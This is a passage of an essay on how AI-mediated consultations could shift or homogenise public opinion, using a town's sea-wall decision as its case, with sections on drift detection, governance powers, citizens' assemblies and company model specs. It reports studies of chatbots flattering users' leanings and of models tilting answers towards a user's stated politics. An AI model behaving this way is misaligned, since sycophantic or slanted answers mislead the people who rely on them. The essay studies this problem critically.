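Weights just above 0.1 are enough in a group of 100 people, and weights above 0.007 are enough in a group of 20,000. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The people in the model also never talk to one another or check facts elsewhere.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 AI agents, all running on the same small language model. The agents held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them, and on every topic their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had instructed the agents to trust the authority, and Shao's replayed discussions showed that language models reach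 consensus more readily than humans do.

The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the diversity of those related to morality, politics or religion. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also checked what happened when the website switched to a newer version of either model, which OpenAI might have trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study.

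The effect was less clear in analyses that followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for differences between them. All six suggested a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They fear a narrowing of values, but they measured the range of topics, which can narrow even if the range of values does not. For example, two people who argue with a chatbot about abortion from opposite sides may use much the same concepts. The results justify a proper experiment but do not show that lock-in is under way.

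### Homogenised opinion or new views

Other studies test more directly whether conversations with AI make people's opinions more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to divide money or whether to support a policy, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. But people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the chatbot to move the two sides further apart.

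Some of this convergence came from learning, because the chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People converged about as much on questions of preference, which have no correct answers, so accuracy can't show whether they learned something or merely absorbed the chatbot's outlook.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found no such convergence when 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models. The spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 points on a 0–10 scale, but had shrunk by 0.13 in deliberative polls on the same proposals. The increase was not clearly larger than in a control group that chatted about travel ($p = 0.07$). Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, which suggests people were responding to similar considerations.

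The six models had very similar effects on opinion. A town that offers residents several competing chatbots may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Smaller studies suggest that AI can expose people to views they would not otherwise meet. In an experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, 2026) found that a chatbot that consistently opposed participants' arguments shifted opinions more. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), networks of 25 participants selected and revised statements over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up the least polarised, though the researchers call this finding preliminary. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that a neutral model drew like-minded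 groups away from extreme views.

However, the same shift in opinion can both lower polarisation and increase homogeneity. A like-minded group may move towards the centre because it has heard new arguments, but if every group moves to the same centre, the town has fewer distinct positions to choose from.

Models that adapt to their users may have the opposite effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models shift towards a user's stated politics. Replacing one side's terms with the other's changed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of paired questions for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that political discussion on Reddit became more polarised but milder in tone after ChatGPT's release.

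The evidence so far does not show that language models simply make everyone think alike. A source seems more likely to bring people's views together if it gives everyone the same balanced account, and to keep them apart if it adapts to each user. But the studies mostly measure short-term effects of models that did not learn from the people they had influenced, so they test only how models affect people, not how those people then affect the models.

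### Records and comparison groups that would detect drift

A slanted summary is easier to detect than its effect on opinion. In the drift example, the summary leans five points every round, while opinion moves only half a point. The council should therefore store each summary with the opinions it was based on, and ask people to rate both on the same scale without telling them which is which. Summaries that lean the same way for several rounds are a warning sign, even if the surveys show no shift in opinion.

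The council also needs a survey from before the system's first use, with questions it can repeat word for word, and a record of residents' reasons in their own words. It should record the date of every update and which of the new training data came from people who had already used the system. Without these records, nobody could later distinguish the views residents already held from those they got from the system.

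Records alone cannot show what caused a change, since a bad winter might also raise support for retreat. Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between how people's preferences develop with it and how they would have developed without it. The council could estimate this difference by randomly choosing 500 residents to receive a sample of their neighbours' original comments instead of the summary, and surveying them alongside 500 who receive the summary. If opinion drifts by half a point a round, the gap between the groups should exceed the margin of error from about the seventh round.

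Neighbours talk, so some of the system's influence would reach the comparison group, and the gap between the groups would understate the system's effect. Assigning whole streets to one group or the other would reduce this problem but make the estimate less precise. Comparison with a similar town without the system would be a further check.

To test whether updates cause the drops that Qiu and colleagues observed, developers could give each new version to a random half of users first. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

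Hardt offers a method that needs no comparison group. In the forecasting example, the first three forecasts were 30, 42 and 46.8, so the forecast rose by 12 and then by 4.8. The second increase is 0.4 times the first, which equals the strength of the forecast's influence. But the method works only if nothing else changes between rounds, so a single storm could make the result wrong.

The sign of value collapse is that new aims stop appearing, which average opinion would not reveal. The council could instead track how widely opinions vary and how many distinct aims residents propose. Every few years, it could also ask a randomly chosen group to list what the town should care about, without using the system or seeing its past summaries. If they keep naming aims that the system's reports omit, the system is narrowing the debate.

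Surveys can have a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. Residents who answer the same questions every spring may therefore come to see the seafront in the council's terms, so some residents should not take the survey until the end.

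## Who commissions, controls and can contest the system

Records and comparison groups can show that a system is shifting opinion, but residents benefit only if someone is required to publish the findings and act on them. Whether the town has really authorised the system's help therefore depends on who chooses the question, who chooses the model and its instructions, who can see the data, who can accept or ignore the result, and who can reopen the decision.

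### Five powers and who holds them

| Power | The council runs the system | A company runs it | A residents' association runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Councillors and officials | The company | The association's active members |
| Choosing the model and its instructions | The council, within limits set by the developer | The company | The association, within limits set by the developer |
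| Seeing the data | The council and its supplier | The company | The association and any supplier |
| Accepting or ignoring the result | The council | The council for the seafront, the company for its own products | The council |
| Reopening the decision | The council, its successors and sometimes a court | The same bodies as for accepting the result | The council, if the association can persuade it |

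Suppose the council asks whether to retreat by 2050 or by 2060. Residents can answer freely, but either answer means retreat. The council can also choose not to ask, or wait until after an election. Voters can punish councillors for this, but only every few years, when they are also judging everything else the council has done. A company answers mainly to its owners and customers, and an association answers to its members, who may all live on the seafront. A right of initiative would help in each case. If 200 residents, 1 per cent of the town, could add an option or force a consultation by signing a petition, no single body would control the agenda.

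A town council that buys a chatbot adds its own instructions to a model someone else has trained. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries for its models, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Under this arrangement, the council would be the developer and residents would be the users, so a resident normally couldn't get the chatbot to ignore the council's instructions.

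An association with some technical skill could instead download an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, and use it on its own computers. No supplier could then change the model halfway through a consultation, although the model would keep any leanings from its training. The council can get part of this protection through a contract that requires the supplier to keep the same version running until the vote.

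Residents' conversations are sensitive because they would reveal which households are frightened and which would settle for little money. A council negotiating compensation could use this to offer them less. But people outside the council need to see the conversations to check its summaries. The town could let each resident see their own record and give an outside auditor access to everything, while keeping individual conversations from the officials who negotiate. Opponents of retreat should help choose the auditor, since one who depends on the council for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

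Governments sometimes ignore the results of a consultation, as France did with many of its climate convention's proposals. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* introduces essays by Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam on digital participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. Both warn that online platforms can produce engagement without real influence unless institutions commit to using the results. A council could also adopt the system's draft without much thought, then tell anyone who complains that the residents wrote it. A clear mandate, announced in advance, would address both problems, especially if it named a councillor who had to defend the decision in public. An association cannot give such a mandate because it doesn't control the budget, so its result is in effect a petition.

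A right to reopen the decision is of little value if the wall is demolished before anyone uses it. The town could allow 500 residents, or an auditor who finds a serious fault, to force a new vote within six months, and forbid demolition until then. The right would also need some limit, because families who have sold their homes and moved inland relied on the decision. Fixed review dates, with an exception for important new evidence, seem a reasonable compromise. Residents could use this right to correct a biased model or a badly chosen question, unless the council also controls the new vote and asks the same question again.

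### Who authorises the procedure

A resident might ask who authorised the council to use the system. The council could put it to a vote, but somebody would have to choose the question, and the resident could ask who authorised them. If a procedure is legitimate only when an earlier legitimate procedure approved it, the chain of approvals never ends, goes round in a circle or begins with a procedure that nobody approved. This problem is older than AI, since no country could vote on who should vote on its first constitution. But AI makes circular approval easier, because the council might use the system to explain the vote on whether to use it.

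One reply is that authority can be provisional. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a global constitution for AI in three stages:

1. AI companies ask their users what they want from the technology, and language models turn the answers into an interim draft within months.
2. People deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
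3. Citizens' assemblies around the world, and finally a global one, ratify, amend or replace it.

Landemore admits that the interim draft would have limited legitimacy. But she points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this exclusion without declaring the constitutions void.

That history supports her only in part, because women had to live under those laws for generations before they were corrected. Interim arrangements also tend to last, so the town could let the council's permission to use the system expire after two years unless residents renew it. Provisional authority is suited only to steps that can be undone, such as drafting a plan for the seafront, and not to demolishing the wall.

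Letting people ratify the procedure later may not settle whether it is legitimate. Elsa ratified her conversion too, and residents who have relied on the system for three years may approve of it partly because of what it told them. The comparison group that receives neighbours' original comments instead of the system's summaries could help test this. If 53 per cent of all voters approve of the system but only 45 per cent of that group do, the summaries may have helped produce the majority. Such a gap would justify a closer look before the council treats the vote as final, though it would not be proof, since people who have used the system also know more about its benefits.

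A society could also use several procedures to avoid depending on any one. Landemore argues that a single model's draft would leave only one set of justifications, all from the company that built it, whereas a team of models might leave a record of the positions they considered and abandoned. She acknowledges that a few companies would still control the models. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society surveyed. Because competing systems can share leanings, using several systems matters less than having different groups run them. The council and the residents' association could each hold a consultation with its own questions, and both results could go on the ballot.

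None of these replies supplies the missing first approval, but they suggest that it was the wrong thing to demand. The town can reasonably start from its existing elections, courts and public meetings, which are imperfect but let residents challenge the council. As in Pettit's account, it matters more whether people can effectively contest the system once it is running.

### An experiment with people who had lost

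Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this willingness in an experiment with 181 people in the United States.

Ninety of the participants first talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work, in an interview designed to last 45 minutes. In a second phase, all 181 voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. After each vote, 86 of them explored a chart that arranged the interviewees by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. They opened at least three profiles with different predicted views, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices. The other participants went straight to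 the result. The result always went against the participant's own vote.

The researchers used a regression that separates the effects of the interview and the display:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Interview} + \beta_2\,\text{Display} + \beta_3\,(\text{Interview} \times \text{Display}) + \text{controls}.$$

In this equation, $\beta_2$ is the effect of the display on people who had not given an interview.

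| Outcome | Effect of the display, in standard deviations | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The display made people more accepting without measurably changing what they thought of the policies, which counts in its favour. It also made them see people they disagreed with as more rational and more worthy of respect. But it had much less effect on people who had been interviewed. For trust, $\beta_3$ was −0.53, so the effect on interviewees was about 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and resented losing more. Residents of the lowest street would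 presumably feel the same.

The experiment is good evidence that hearing other people's experiences can make a loss easier to accept. It cannot show that the decisions deserved acceptance, because they didn't come from a fair count. The researchers fixed each result in advance and selected sets of profiles whose average predicted support matched it. Each participant therefore saw a group that leaned against their own position on the $30 wage. This let the researchers study how people on both sides react to losing, but it also means that participants' trust rose in a process designed to make every one of them lose.

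Some participants suspected this and wondered whether the percentages were real. One was reassured that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The recording was genuine, but the researchers had chosen the crowd to fit the result. A council could do the same with recordings of real residents, and few people would be able to tell.

A follow-up experiment could give some participants an honest result and others a rigged one, and test whether the display helps them tell the difference. If the display raised trust equally in both groups, the town would need another way to establish that a decision was fair before using it. An auditor could confirm the count, and software could then pick the profiles at random from everyone who took part.

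The study is also limited because the decisions did not affect participants' lives, and because those who did not see the display received so little explanation that almost any account might have helped. Fulay and colleagues also note that they studied only people who had lost.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Consultations such as these leave the developer in control of the model itself. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to involve the public in designing a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. It built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. The developer then trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones.

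The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, after finding in a trial that such people gave poor data. The participants used a modified version of Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and to cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

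The researchers ranked the statements by the Polis score for agreement across groups and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723. There were two opinion groups, so a statement equally popular in both needed about 85 per cent support in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723). The method therefore favoured principles that few people would dispute.

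The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans of any political leaning, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

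This gave participants real influence over a model's content, and the researchers published the data so that others could check their choices. But the researchers kept most of the five powers. They set the question, wrote 21 starting statements and decided what counted as relevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. That is reasonable, but the public might have wanted to discuss whether a model should have one. Participants also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles, such as helpfulness and avoiding offence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs to the model, and that they had no direct measure of how well it followed its constitution.

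The experiment also did not commit Anthropic to anything later. The company published a new constitution in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

### What the companies ask of their models

That constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI revised on 29 October 2026, are the companies' public accounts of how their models should behave. These documents influence any consultation that uses those models.

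OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to support human agency. OpenAI made it one of the Spec's five values, and describes it as strengthening people's "ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid encouraging dependence they would not endorse on reflection.

Anthropic's constitution includes guidance on users' independent judgement that is especially relevant to the town. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to be wary of promoting its own views, because a model that talks to so many people could affect society far more than one person could. It also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the idea of manipulation as hidden influence, and it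 also misses open pressure. The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models not to steer users towards an agenda, including by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. That rule would cover the true but selective facts about the sea wall.

The documents differ most on legitimate power. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider whether people gained the power through a fair process, whether others can check and undo it, and whether it is used openly. OpenAI relies more on its chain of command, the rules about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view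 of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI also sets firm limits on what anyone may instruct its models to do, and Anthropic also ranks its own instructions above those of its customers and users.

A model that judges legitimacy for itself applies a standard that a company wrote, and it may misjudge a dispute when it has only some of the facts. A model that follows its instructions leaves the judgement to people, but offers less protection if those people are abusing their power. Neither approach would do much to limit the council's control of the agenda. Both companies let customers restrict a model to certain topics, so both would probably accept an instruction to discuss only how to retreat, and not whether to.

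The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what a model should do in hard cases. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

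Publishing the two documents still helps, because an auditor can test a model against them. But the companies that wrote the documents can rewrite them, and residents whose consultation depends on the documents have no vote on their contents.

### Citizen deliberation on AI

Similar concerns have led to proposals to let citizens decide how to govern AI itself. In September 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

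Audrey Tang has argued for citizen deliberation on AI for several years. In a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang recommended assemblies of randomly selected people. Tang's argument is partly about accountability. After a consultation of about a thousand Americans, Tang concluded that nobody wanted OpenAI to keep adjusting one model for everyone without explanation.

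In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), from a public archive of speeches, Tang argues that society's capacity to check for damage has to keep pace with AI, and that the checks must be open and verifiable. Tang does not think all AI development has to slow down, and says safe uses such as translation should accelerate. SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), a discussion with Tang from the month before, covers how people can keep the ability to understand, question, change, repair and leave AI systems. It distinguishes reversible matters, where people can experiment freely, from irreversible ones, which need stricter testing and accountability. The town could apply this distinction by experimenting with summaries and drafts while protecting the vote on the wall.

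In Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the two authors call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They compare the race between AI developers to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory in which everyone does best by cooperating but will do so only if they trust the others. For example, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing while the other holds back is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. A company that expects its rival to hold back with probability $p$ should hold back too if

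$$4p > 3p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Reliable assurance could raise $p$ above that threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems. Landemore and Tang object that these evaluators cannot reassure a rival government, because the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible.

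Much depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and assurance would not help. A government that expects AI to bring lasting military dominance may see the race that way. There is also some tension with Landemore's proposal of a month earlier, which relied on the AI companies to run the first global consultation because only they could reach enough people quickly. She wanted the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies would not own the process they had started.

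Other groups are building such institutions from the bottom up. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with more than thirty supporting organisations, is designing a toolkit for community assemblies and has made recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Lack of capacity may be a bigger obstacle than lack of enthusiasm. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack what they need to govern deliberation that uses AI.

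An assembly can be useful without making every decision. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The town could try this on a small scale by having fifty residents, chosen by lot, question the council and the auditor after each consultation about how they had used the system. If the residents found that the council had misused it, they could order a new vote on a question that the council did not write.
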